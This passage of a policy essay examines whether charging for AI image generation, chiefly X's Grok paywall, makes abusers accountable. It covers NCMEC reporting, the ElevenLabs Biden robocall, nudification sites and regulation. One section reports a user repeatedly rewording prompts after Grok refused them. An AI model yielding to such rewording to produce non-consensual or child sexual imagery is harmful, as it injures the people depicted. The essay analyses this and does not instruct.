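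A provider can suspend an account without knowing who owns it. Payment matters for penalties that go beyond the account and for keeping a banned user from coming back.

### What a provider learns from a payment

When a customer pays by card online, the provider usually works through a payment processor. The provider can get the name and address the customer typed, the card's last four digits and expiry date, and the country of the bank that issued it. The name is weak evidence of who paid, because the usual checks cover the card number, the security code and perhaps the postcode, and a purchase can often go through with a made-up name.

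The bank knows who its customer is. It will not normally tell a software company, but it will tell the police if they make a proper legal request. A card payment therefore gives investigators a lead, but the provider itself may know little more about a paying user than about a free one.

Tracing a buyer takes more steps when the purchase goes through a phone's app store. Apple or Google takes the money and gives the provider a record of the transaction without the buyer's name or card number, so investigators have to go to the app store and then perhaps to a bank. Some of Grok's new subscribers evidently paid this way, because the 18% jump in revenue that Virginia alleges in its lawsuit was in mobile in-app sales.

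Paying with a prepaid card can make a user impossible to trace. In many countries people can buy low-value cards with cash and without showing identification, so the last record may be of a supermarket sale. App-store gift cards raise the same problem.

A payment can also help a provider enforce bans without identifying the user by name. Payment processors can recognise the same card on a new account, so the provider can refuse a card that a banned user has used before. A new card is harder to get than a new email address, which is free and takes a minute. For banned users who keep returning on throwaway accounts, this obstacle may matter more than anything the card reveals about them. But it works only for direct card payments, since the provider never sees the card behind an app-store purchase.

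On 5 December 2025, less than six weeks before X's statement about accountability, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One of the three grounds was the "verified" tick that X sells to subscribers. The Commission found that anyone could pay for verified status "without the company meaningfully verifying who is behind the account", as PPC Land quotes it.

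The Commission was concerned that people reading X might mistake impostors for genuine account holders. UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from Poland's communications regulator, explains that the Act does not require platforms to verify their users but forbids them to suggest they have when they haven't. The finding therefore doesn't rule out that the police could trace a subscriber through a bank. It does mean that nobody should treat a paid X account as a verified identity. X announced no new checks when it made image requests a paid feature.

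### When the payer is somebody else

Sometimes a payment leads to a real person who had nothing to do with the abuse. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft says members collected login details that customers had accidentally exposed online, used them to get into paid AI services, and resold the access. Some buyers made intimate images of celebrities without their consent.

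These services already had identified, paying customers, which is what a paywall is meant to achieve. But the group used stolen login details, so billing records led to the companies it had stolen from and could not identify its members. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, after a court had let it seize a website central to the operation.

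Illicit resale of access to AI models has continued. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that hackers were using this access, among other tools. Its warning was about cyberattacks rather than pictures, but resale hides the user in both cases.

Theft and resale lower the probability of finding the right person in the first step of the example, and they create some probability of accusing the wrong one. A provider that finds abuse on a paid account should check whether the logins fit the owner's usual places and devices before reporting the owner.

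Casual abusers will rarely go looking for stolen access, so this weakness matters mainly for people who make such pictures as a business.

### ElevenLabs and the fake Biden call

The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs offers a better case for payment than X does. It released a public test version in January 2023, and within days 4chan users were posting clips in which celebrities' cloned voices said racist and violent things. After looking at where the clips came from, ElevenLabs announced at the end of the month that free, anonymous accounts had made almost all the malicious audio, and that it would limit cloning to paid plans, which started at $5 a month. It also said it could trace any clip to the account that made it.

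This finding is ElevenLabs' own statement, and the company published no figures. Still, neither Midjourney nor X publicly reported making the same check. If the finding is right, ElevenLabs had good reason to think that ending free access would remove most of the abuse.

A year later someone used the paid service to make one of the best-known political deepfakes so far. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a voice like Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Pindrop, a firm that detects synthetic speech, concluded that the voice came from ElevenLabs' software. On 26 January, five days after the calls, Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible.

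The public instead learned who was behind it from Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, who told NBC News in February that he had made the recording for Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Carpenter said he was paid $150 for the job, which took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1, probably the discounted first month of the cheapest plan. He had text messages and records of the $150 to support his story. Kramer then admitted arranging the call. Meanwhile, state investigators had traced the calls through phone companies to a firm in Texas.

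No published account seems to credit ElevenLabs' billing records with identifying either man. The records may have helped in private, and they would have been a useful backup if Carpenter had kept quiet. But a subscription could identify only Carpenter, who made the audio file, and the person who planned the call didn't need an account.

In September 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, fined Kramer $6 million, mainly because the calls displayed someone else's phone number. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges. Carpenter, who said he had not known how Kramer would use the recording, lost his account and does not seem to have faced charges.

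Payment clearly did not prevent the call, since $1 is too little to deter someone who is earning $150. ElevenLabs found the account by matching the clip to it, which the company had said in 2023 it could also do for free accounts. The payment probably gave the company a name, or at least a card, to link to the account once it had found it.

The call was also unusually easy to detect. Thousands of people heard it, Biden could deny it, and specialists analysed it within days because an election was under way. Hardly any of this applies to a fake nude in a private chat.

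### Noticing abuse and passing it on

American law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes the reports to the police, but only once they actually know about it. Shehan (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law does not require platforms to search for such material, or to send timely and substantive information when they report it.

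If the plaintiffs in a class action against xAI are right, a large amount of abusive material can go unreported. One plaintiff, a woman from Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to turn one photo of her at about age 11 into roughly 7,000 sexual images and videos. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports her claim that xAI sent NCMEC only one tip about her, in February 2026, after an especially violent request. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material), the tip included the original photo but none of the images made from it.

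She also alleges that xAI did not answer when investigators asked for the stepfather's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Her lawyers, at Lieff Cabraser, say this held up the investigation for weeks. xAI did not respond to either outlet's request for comment, and no court has ruled on the claims. If they are true, one report in 7,000 pictures was enough to start an investigation, and the longest delay came afterwards, because xAI did not hand over information it would normally hold about any user, free or paying.

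xAI's reports had the same fault on a large scale in 2025. The company sent NCMEC more than 135,000 that year, and over 90% were at first useless to the police because they said too little about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. NCMEC met xAI's staff about it and eventually had to take the matter to X Corp., after which xAI sent the old reports again with more detail.

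Fernández (2026), who heads xAI's government affairs in the Americas, described the corrections in a letter to the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley. By 10 January 2026, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. New reports would include names, email addresses and phone numbers where xAI had them, along with IP addresses and session data. xAI would keep the information for 12 months.

That date is one or two days after the Grok paywall began. In the same few weeks, xAI started charging for image requests, partly in the name of accountability, and finished sending police the user details it had already collected. The second measure probably did much more to make users accountable. While more than nine reports in ten were unusable, the chance of a penalty was close to zero however well xAI knew its customers.

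The repair may not be complete. Fernández wrote that every report in 2026 had the fuller information, which is hard to reconcile with the Wyoming allegations about February. In August NCMEC was satisfied that xAI had improved, but credited it with including location information in only "the majority of reports", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

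According to the same summary, xAI now reports a user's name, date of birth, email address, screen name, user identifier, IP address and profile link, along with the prompt if there is one. Payment details are not on the list, and Fernández did not mention them either. The police can still ask for them later, but if payment were central to how xAI holds people to account, we would expect payment details to be among the first things it passes on.

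Investigators can often identify a suspect from an IP address, without payment records. *New Mexico man arrested for allegedly using AI to make child porn* (Knowles, 2026) reports that police in New Mexico arrested a man in January 2026 for allegedly making sexual images of children with AI apps other than Grok. NCMEC had passed on a tip about an IP address, which investigators traced to him. Payment records would add most where a suspect has hidden their connection, for example with a virtual private network (VPN), but paid with a card in their own name.

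### What happened to people who misused Grok

xAI gave its own figures for enforcement in July 2026, in a lawsuit against one of its users. It claimed that so far that year it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, which had led to at least 244 arrests, according to Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*.

The count of reports for 2026 is about 53,000 lower than the one Fernández gave three months earlier, in April, which was more than 127,000. A running total should not fall. xAI may have counted different things or withdrawn duplicates, but it has not publicly explained the difference. It also did not say how many of the suspended accounts were paid accounts, how many belonged to the same people, or how many had made pictures of adults.

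The number of reports a company files is a poor measure of enforcement, because a large total can come from an oversensitive filter as easily as from diligence. Amazon's AI division sent NCMEC about 1.1 million reports in 2025, and human review found that 99.6% were false alarms, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. Nothing suggests that xAI's reports are anywhere near that inaccurate.

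The arrests allow a rough estimate of how often a report leads to a serious penalty. xAI's 135,000 reports in 2025 seem to have concerned about 28,000 users, or nearly five reports each. If that ratio held in 2026, the 73,604 reports concerned about 15,400 people, and 244 arrests would be 1.6% of them. With Fernández's higher count, it would be 0.9%. Both are well below the 5% in the invented example. The true figure should rise as investigations finish, and xAI might never learn of arrests in some of the countries where reported people live. Some of the people reported may also have done nothing illegal.

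Only a few of the cases are known in any detail.

| Place | What police or plaintiffs allege | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | A man of 67 used Grok on photos of children and women | Arrest in February 2026, eight charges, civil suit by xAI |
| Wyoming | A stepfather made about 7,000 images from one photo | Charges; he died two days later |
| Wisconsin | A classmate's adult relative used a girl's graduation photo | Arrest and charges |
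| Arkansas | A photographer used pictures of young clients | Arrest in June 2026, over 200 charges, civil suit by xAI |
| Pennsylvania | A shopping-mall worker altered a photo of a teenage girl | Charges by October 2026 |

The Arkansas details come from OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026), a machine-written summary, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1619* (2026), which adds that police reportedly found about 1,700 abuse images and videos on the man's phone. Tech Times UK's *Mall Worker Used Grok AI To Turn Photo of Teenage Girl* (2026) covers the Pennsylvania case, in which police also allegedly found covertly recorded videos. None of the five cases is known to have ended in a conviction, and no published account of them seems to mention that investigators found the suspect through payment data.

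The South Carolina case is the best documented, because xAI sued the man, Terry Harwood. xAI alleges that he opened one account on 8 December 2025 and another two days later under a different identity, then uploaded ordinary photos and asked for explicit versions. xAI's systems detected this, and its reports to NCMEC reached a state task force, which arrested him on 26 February, according to IBTimes UK's *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM*. The state's account, reported by the local outlet Greer News, confirms that NCMEC reports led investigators to him. The criminal case was still pending in July.

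Detection, reporting and police action can all work even when accounts are in false names, as they did in this case. Payment may have played no part, though. Harwood's alleged use continued until at least 18 February, almost six weeks after the paywall began. But he had accounts with xAI itself, whose separate app was still free at the time, and the reports on the lawsuit don't mention whether he paid.

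The case also shows how slowly the process can move. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reports that, according to xAI, Grok refused some of his prompts and he kept rewording them. xAI says this went on for about ten weeks. A system that recorded the refusals could have closed the accounts much earlier, regardless of who owned them.

xAI wants more from Harwood than a ban. It argues that under its terms of service he should cover what it may have to pay if his victims sue the company, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). This is accountability of a sort, but it would mainly protect xAI. Few individuals could pay such a bill, and a victim gains nothing from having it passed to someone who can't.

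All the known criminal cases are based on pictures of children. xAI accuses Harwood of targeting women too, but all eight charges against him are for the sexual exploitation of minors. This is because platforms in the United States must report sexual images of children but have no equivalent duty to tell the authorities who has made a fake nude of an adult. An adult victim usually has to find the picture, work out who made it and persuade the police to ask the provider for records.

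The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that children appeared in less than 1% of the sexualised images that Grok made for X around the New Year. There seems to be no public record of a Grok user being arrested over images of adults alone, and xAI's count of suspensions does not list such cases separately. In *Letter to X re Nudify Apps* (2026), the Office of Senator Ossoff asked X and xAI how many user reports of sexual images made with Grok they had received in the past year, and what they had done about them. The companies do not seem to have published an answer.

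## Weighing the revenue and the provider's legal duties

Charging for access always brings the provider money, even though it may rarely lead investigators to an abuser. When X limited image requests to subscribers in January 2026, critics accused it of selling the abuse. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the British prime minister's spokesperson as saying the change turned the creation of "unlawful images into a premium service". Ashley St Clair called it "a money grab". The charity Refuge described the paywall as the monetization of abuse and said it was "allowing X to profit from harm". Bouchaud of AI Forensics was less blunt, telling EUobserver that X had taken "some minor action", but that older pictures were still up and new sexualised ones kept appearing.

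A company can answer this charge by pointing out that a paywall leaves far fewer people able to make the pictures and creates a record of who paid. Refuge partly accepted both points, but replied that traceability is little comfort when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in a conviction. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people can easily get around the record by using false details and temporary payment methods. A company can also say that pictures cost money to make and that the fee only covers the cost.

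People who say X monetized abuse may mean that it earned money from abusers, that it introduced the paywall to earn that money, or that the money gives it a reason to tolerate abuse. X could have earned the money without planning to, and even a company that never planned to profit from abuse could become reluctant to ban paying customers.

### What X earned

One month's access to the image editor on X cost €9.39, EUobserver found. St Clair had been paying $8 a month in the United States. SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI, disclosed its subscriber numbers in 2026 as it prepared to go public. About 4.4 million people were paying for X's Premium plans and 1.9 million for a separate Grok plan, Social Media Today reports. Premium subscribers were less than 1% of X's 550 million users. Fortune (2026) puts the paying share of Grok's users at 1.6%, compared with roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025.

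None of these figures shows how many people subscribed because of the paywall. EUobserver cites an estimate of 1.4 million paying X users in 2024, so the number had probably grown a lot since then, but people had many other reasons to subscribe. The only public evidence about the days in question seems to be Virginia's allegation that X's mobile in-app revenue rose 18% in one day.

For a rough estimate, suppose that all 4.4 million Premium subscribers paid $8 a month through the app. X would take in about $1.2 million on an ordinary day. An extra 18% would be about $210,000, or 26,000 new subscribers. Five such days would add 132,000 subscribers and $1.1 million. If they all stayed for a year, they would pay about $12.7 million. Many subscribers pay on the website, which would make these figures too high, while others have more expensive plans, which would make them too low. The app stores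 also normally keep a share.

So X probably did earn money from the paywall, though not much for a company its size. X and xAI together had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026), SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion that year and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At the 2025 rate of loss, $1.1 million would cover about an hour and a half.

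The pictures caused very little of those losses, so the losses do little to support the reply that a fee only covers costs. During the surge, Grok posted roughly 489,000 images a day. At Runware's resale price of 2.2 cents each, they cost about $11,000 a day, far less than the estimated $210,000 in extra sales. The fee also has little to do with what each subscriber costs, as the table shows for an $8 plan.

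| Pictures in a month | Cost at 2.2 cents each | Left from an $8 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.22 | $7.78 |
| 100 | $2.20 | $5.80 |
| 364 | $8.01 | About nothing |
| 1,800 (60 a day) | $39.60 | A loss of $31.60 |

A heavy user may well cost X more than they pay, but someone who subscribes for one evening to humiliate one person is among the most profitable customers X can have.

### Whether X meant to profit

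Some evidence suggests that X was thinking about sales. The message it showed free users when it refused them access included a link to subscribe, and SpaceX's filing, as quoted by Social Media Today, lists "increasing X Premium subscriber conversion" among its plans for growth. But companies with a paid plan nearly always want more subscribers, so this is weak evidence that X wanted to sell abusive images in particular.

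X's other decisions don't fit that motive well. It left the edit button free on the same site, and xAI's own app stayed free for about ten more weeks. A company that wanted to charge for undressing people in pictures would be unlikely to offer a free way to do the same thing. On 14 January X also announced that the Grok account would stop making such pictures for subscribers, which removed that reason to subscribe. It did this under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*, so the decision doesn't prove good intentions either.

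The timing suggests that X was responding hurriedly to those regulators. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok. X already had a system for limiting features to subscribers, so a paywall was probably the quickest restriction it could introduce. St Clair, too, thought X was acting because it expected more inquiries, although she also accused it of wanting the money.

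French prosecutors have looked at a different motive. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) links to a March 2026 report in Le Monde that they suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. X's user numbers rose from 520 million in December 2025 to 550 million in March 2026, but nobody has shown that the scandal caused the increase. If the prosecutors are right, the profit came from the attention, and a paywall that reduced the number of pictures would have tended to reduce that profit.

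### Whether the money makes a company tolerate abuse

X earned advertising revenue even from abusers who used Grok for free. Its advertising sales in 2025 were $1.8 billion, or about $3.30 for each of its 550 million users. A subscriber who stays for a year pays $96. Banning an abuser who subscribes therefore costs X roughly thirty times as much as banning an average free user.

Other costs could outweigh the subscription revenue. If the scandal drove away 1% of X's advertising, X would lose $18 million a year, more than the estimated $12.7 million from all the new subscribers. Ofcom can also fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If all $3.2 billion counted as qualifying revenue, the maximum fine would be about $320 million. On those figures, even if every new subscriber were an abuser, X would expect to lose money by keeping them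 unless it thought the chance of the maximum fine was below about 4%.

The revenue incentive to tolerate abuse is therefore real but weak for a large company that regulators and advertisers are watching. It is stronger without that scrutiny. It can also lead to abuse that nobody decided to tolerate, because a company can understaff its safety team. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

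Companies sometimes keep taking money from nudification services after promising to stop. In June 2025 Meta announced a crackdown on ads for these services. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) counted more than 25,000 such ads on Meta's platforms in 2025, with at least 4,431 appearing between early December and the time of the article. Indicator, which investigates online deception, also reported that X was selling a blue tick to a popular nudification service. Neither case shows that the company wanted this business. These advertisers disguise what they sell, and Meta may have been bad at spotting them.

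To find out whether X tolerates abuse by people who pay, we would need to know how often it bans subscribers and free users for the same kind of picture. xAI's published total of suspended accounts doesn't separate the two groups.

### What people pay nudification services

Nudification services sell nothing but abuse, and they show that many people will pay for it. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, examines 20 websites that sell nudification. Cui and colleagues call it the first systematic audit of such services. In an article for USENIX, which runs the conference, the researchers mention one site that claims more than 100,000 users a day.

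Customers often have to buy credits in packages. *Don't Look at This Photograph*, by Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, shows services that sell credits under names such as "gems" and "desires". A new customer has to buy at least the smallest package, so a price of 6 cents a picture understates what they must spend to start.

Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 of these websites in July 2025 for *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. Indicator used their review to estimate that the trade may be worth up to $36 million a year. That figure is an upper limit, although Ding and colleagues cite it as more than $36 million. Even if every customer of these sites had moved to Grok and spent the same amount there, the revenue of X and xAI would have risen by only about 1%.

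Combined visits to ten of the leading sites rose 4% in six months, to more than 10 million in October 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). One of them, Clothoff, had 1.98 million visits, over twice its earlier monthly average. If the whole $36 million went to those ten sites, they would earn about 30 cents a visit. Most visits probably end without a purchase, so even on these sites a price seems to turn many people away.

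Those who do pay often have motives that a small fee won't deter. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from a research group that studies online harm, analysed requests for deepfakes and the discussions around them. It found sexual motives but concluded that control and power mattered more. Many people wanted to publicly humiliate the person in the picture. Someone with that aim has little reason to care whether a deepfake costs $2 or $8.

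Gibson and colleagues found that most of the sites they studied also had affiliate programmes, which pay commissions of up to 50% to people whose links bring in buyers. Graphika reports that one prominent service claims its affiliates have made $2.6 million, but could not verify the figure. If it is true, and the service paid affiliates half of each sale, their links produced $5.2 million in sales.

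*It Takes a Forum* (2026) traces this promotion across six Reddit forums for AI-made sexual content. Of 17,386 users, 1,543 (8.9%) mentioned at least one commercial nudification app, and most of the ten busiest promoters shared referral links to several apps. A paid market can therefore spread abuse through referral commissions, which free tools do not offer.

*From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identifies 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a mainstream marketplace for freelance work. About 83% advertised features that make deepfakes possible, and three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. But more than half aimed their offers at people who sell content on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, so many of their customers may have wanted an invented model rather than a picture of somebody they knew.

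All this shows that a determined minority will pay, but not what share of casual Grok users would, because the customers of a nudification site went looking for one. The revenue estimates may also include money from people who got nothing for it, since some of the advertisements that Indicator found on Meta led to services that did not deliver the promised nudes.

### Cutting off payments and apps

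A paid service depends on payment processors, so outsiders can put pressure on it through them. In a 2025 letter, the attorneys general of 47 American states asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay to refuse sellers of deepfake nudes. According to Ding and colleagues, the attorneys general complained that some sellers displayed the payment firms' logos on their websites.

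The letter had no obvious result. In March 2026, Graphika still found services that claimed to accept several kinds of payment. Nudification sites can also get around a card company's refusal to process their payments. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that some took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. When an intermediary is used, the card company may see only the intermediary's name. Some sellers also take cryptocurrency, which doesn't require a card company.

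Payment is one of several services that these sites buy from well-known companies. Amazon or Cloudflare seemed to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Losing one supplier can force a site to close, as MrDeepfakes claimed happened to it, but a site that loses its payment processor can usually look for another. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that some sites had shut down but that the trade as a whole had adapted.

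Pressure on promoters may work better than it seems to. *It Takes a Forum* reports that mentions of one heavily promoted app dwindled on Reddit after terms of service changed in October 2025. Promoters paid by commission have no reason to continue once the commission stops, though they can immediately start promoting a competitor.

App stores can act faster than payment firms because they control what people can install. By early June 2026, Apple and Google had removed 43 apps, but they were acting on a list from journalists at Indicator. One face-swapping app promoted in Meta's advertisements had more than 100,000 downloads from Google's store. Removing apps also doesn't affect websites.

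On 9 January Nolan reported that three American senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, had asked Apple and Google to use this power against X itself by removing the X and Grok apps until Musk dealt with the images. Neither company seems to have done so. Removing X for everyone is a much bigger step than removing an obscure face-swapping app, and both stores normally take a cut of the subscriptions people buy through them.

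British law allows a stronger form of this pressure. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom has not announced an application against X. If a court ordered payment providers to withdraw, it would hurt a paywalled feature more than a free one, because new customers could not buy access.

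### What British and EU regulators ask

On the day the paywall began, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that the paywall "doesn't change our fundamental issue". The Commission did not want such images with or without a paid subscription. On 26 January, as the Commission opened a formal case, another spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that child sexual abuse material was "not a premium privilege" and that no company would make money in Europe by violating fundamental rights, according to Polskie Radio. The legal cases, though, depend on risks and safeguards, and a breach can be proved without showing that the company profited.

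On 12 January, Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act into whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content, taken appropriate steps to keep people from seeing it, and removed it quickly. A platform must also update its risk assessment before making a significant change. This duty matters most for the editing feature that X added in December. It could apply to a paywall too, since limiting a feature to subscribers changes who uses it and how.

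In October 2026 Ofcom announced that it had gathered and analysed its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied. If it finds reasonable grounds to think that X failed, it will issue a provisional decision, and X can respond before the final one. Ofcom had apparently issued no provisional decision by early December. It has narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles complaints and reports. It dropped the question of age checks after X closed a gap that had let accounts see pornography without completing a check.

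Whether the British Act covers an AI-made picture depends largely on where the picture appears. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that an AI-made picture shared by a user on a social network counts as user content, like any other post. A chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Ofcom said in January that because of such gaps it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. An abuser who moved from the Grok account to Grok's own app was therefore beyond the investigation's reach, whether or not they paid.

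Ofcom still got changes there by negotiating, without finding that anyone had broken the law. Grok's developer blocked users from making or viewing pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Later it stopped people with British internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornography with Grok's image generator. These limits apply to subscribers too.

The European Commission announced the EU's case in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create. They must also make a special risk assessment before launching a feature likely to change those risks greatly, according to the provisions at issue, which are listed in Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The Commission is asking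 whether X made one for Grok. This case is separate from the December 2025 fine, part of which concerned paid verification.

A paywall could count in X's favour here as a measure to reduce risk, but X would have to show that it worked. A Commission official said in January that X had lacked "effective mitigating measures", even though the paywall and the output safeguard were already in place. The case was still open when Vergnolle, a legal scholar, wrote about it on 3 December 2026. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". If the Commission agrees with her that Grok belonged in those reports, X had failed in its duty to assess risks well before it introduced the paywall.

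### The EU ban on nudification systems

A more specific rule began to apply on 2 December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds it to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The rule bans selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

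A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such material, as the typical nudification site is. A provider of a general-purpose generator like Grok also breaks it if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent it. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

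The passages on the ban never mention price. Their list of possible safeguards includes refusal training, filters, abuse detection and "usage restrictions", and a company might argue that a paywall is a usage restriction. But safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A paywall alone would almost certainly not meet that standard, because anyone with $8 could still generate a fake nude.

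The definition of intimate parts leaves a large gap. It covers genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and the regulation excludes partial nudity that reveals none of these. Most of the sexualised pictures that the Grok account posted showed people in underwear or swimwear, so many probably fell outside the ban on intimate material. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions a fake picture of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini, which was part of the outrage that led to the ban but which the ban would probably not cover. The definition does fit the nudity and sexual activity that AI Forensics found in conversations from Grok's own app.

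Whether users earn money can affect their duties under the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that these duties do not apply to people engaged in "a purely personal non-professional activity". A man who makes a fake nude of a neighbour for himself is probably exempt from this ban, although national criminal law may still apply to him. Someone who makes such pictures for a living is not exempt.

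Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A fine of €35 million equals the revenue from about 3.7 million monthly subscriptions at €9.39 each. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will share enforcement, and the Commission has powers over AI systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

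The ban has had little visible effect so far. UA.News, summarizing a Politico report, says that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites in the EU were still reachable on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators, and eleven countries had made only temporary appointments. On the same day, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. Such requests can lead to investigations and fines, but Axadle Times points out that they don't mean a company has broken the law. The Commission did not send requests to payment firms, but Bruna Martins dos Santos, of the human rights organisation Witness, wants regulators to oversee them too.

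### Liability in the United States

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. Whether it protects X depends largely on whether an image made by Grok counts as the user's content or X's own. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, told Fortune that liability for AI-made images is murky because "it is the platform itself" that generates them at scale. Whether the user paid should not affect the answer, since Grok generates images the same way for free users and subscribers.

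Payment could still matter in other ways. In American copyright law, for example, a company can be liable for its users' infringement if it profits directly from the infringement and could have stopped it. A paywall would make both points easier to prove, because the company sells access to the feature and can cut off any subscriber. Whether a court would apply similar reasoning to fake nudes is uncertain. Virginia included the 18% revenue jump in its complaint against X, so the state's lawyers evidently consider it relevant.

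The connection between revenue and abuse is much clearer when a company sells only a tool for abuse, because it can't claim that most of its customers had harmless purposes. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024, and the number of services had grown to 22 by February 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*).

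## Counting who is shut out and comparing the alternatives

Lawsuits over AI-made pictures involve companies, abusers and victims, but most of the people a paywall affects are none of these. In the earlier invented example, the paywall drove away about 53 innocent users for every abuser. Many of them lost only a source of entertainment, but some lost a tool they could not easily replace.

### People who cannot pay

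The World Bank's Global Findex survey gives a rough idea of who could pay. Interviewers for the 2025 edition questioned about 145,000 adults in 141 economies during 2024, according to Microfinance Gateway's *Global Findex Database*. They found that 79% of adults had a financial account and 1.3 billion had none.

People with a financial account may still be unable to subscribe to an American chatbot. The World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025) counts mobile money accounts, which a foreign company may not accept. It reports that more than half of accounts in low- and middle-income countries work by card or phone, which leaves many that don't. The Better Than Cash Alliance, which promotes digital payments, reports that only 42% of adults in those countries paid a merchant digitally in the past year, including 20% in Africa and 15% in South Asia.

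These figures probably overstate how many would-be users a paywall excludes. Anyone who wants to use a chatbot already has internet access, and some people who pay cash in shops could pay by card online. But the figures leave out people who have a card but no money to spare. An $8 subscription is 4% of a monthly income of $200 and 0.2% of an income of $4,000.

Some college students get free plans, but schoolchildren rarely have their own payment card and depend on a parent who is willing to pay.

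### Researchers and people who need anonymity

People using free accounts uncovered much of what the public knows about Grok's failures, such as the free routes that X left open. A newspaper can afford $8, but subscribing lets the company identify the tester. The tests also look like abuse, so the company may ban the tester, who then cannot continue if the company allows only one account per person. A provider can exempt approved researchers from bans, but it then chooses who studies it.

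Other people need anonymity for their safety. A woman planning to leave a violent partner may want to ask a chatbot about housing. Her partner could notice a subscription on a bank statement or open her saved chats on her laptop. Using ChatGPT without an account avoids both problems, because it requires no payment and, according to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, signed-out chats last only for the current session in the same browser. A dissident may fear that the police will ask the company for records. A company cannot hand over a name it never collected, although it may still have an IP address.

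Nearly all of these needs concern text. A satirist mocking a dictator might need anonymity to make pictures, but probably few people need it to edit a stranger's photo. Closing anonymous image editing would therefore harm legitimate users much less than closing anonymous chat.

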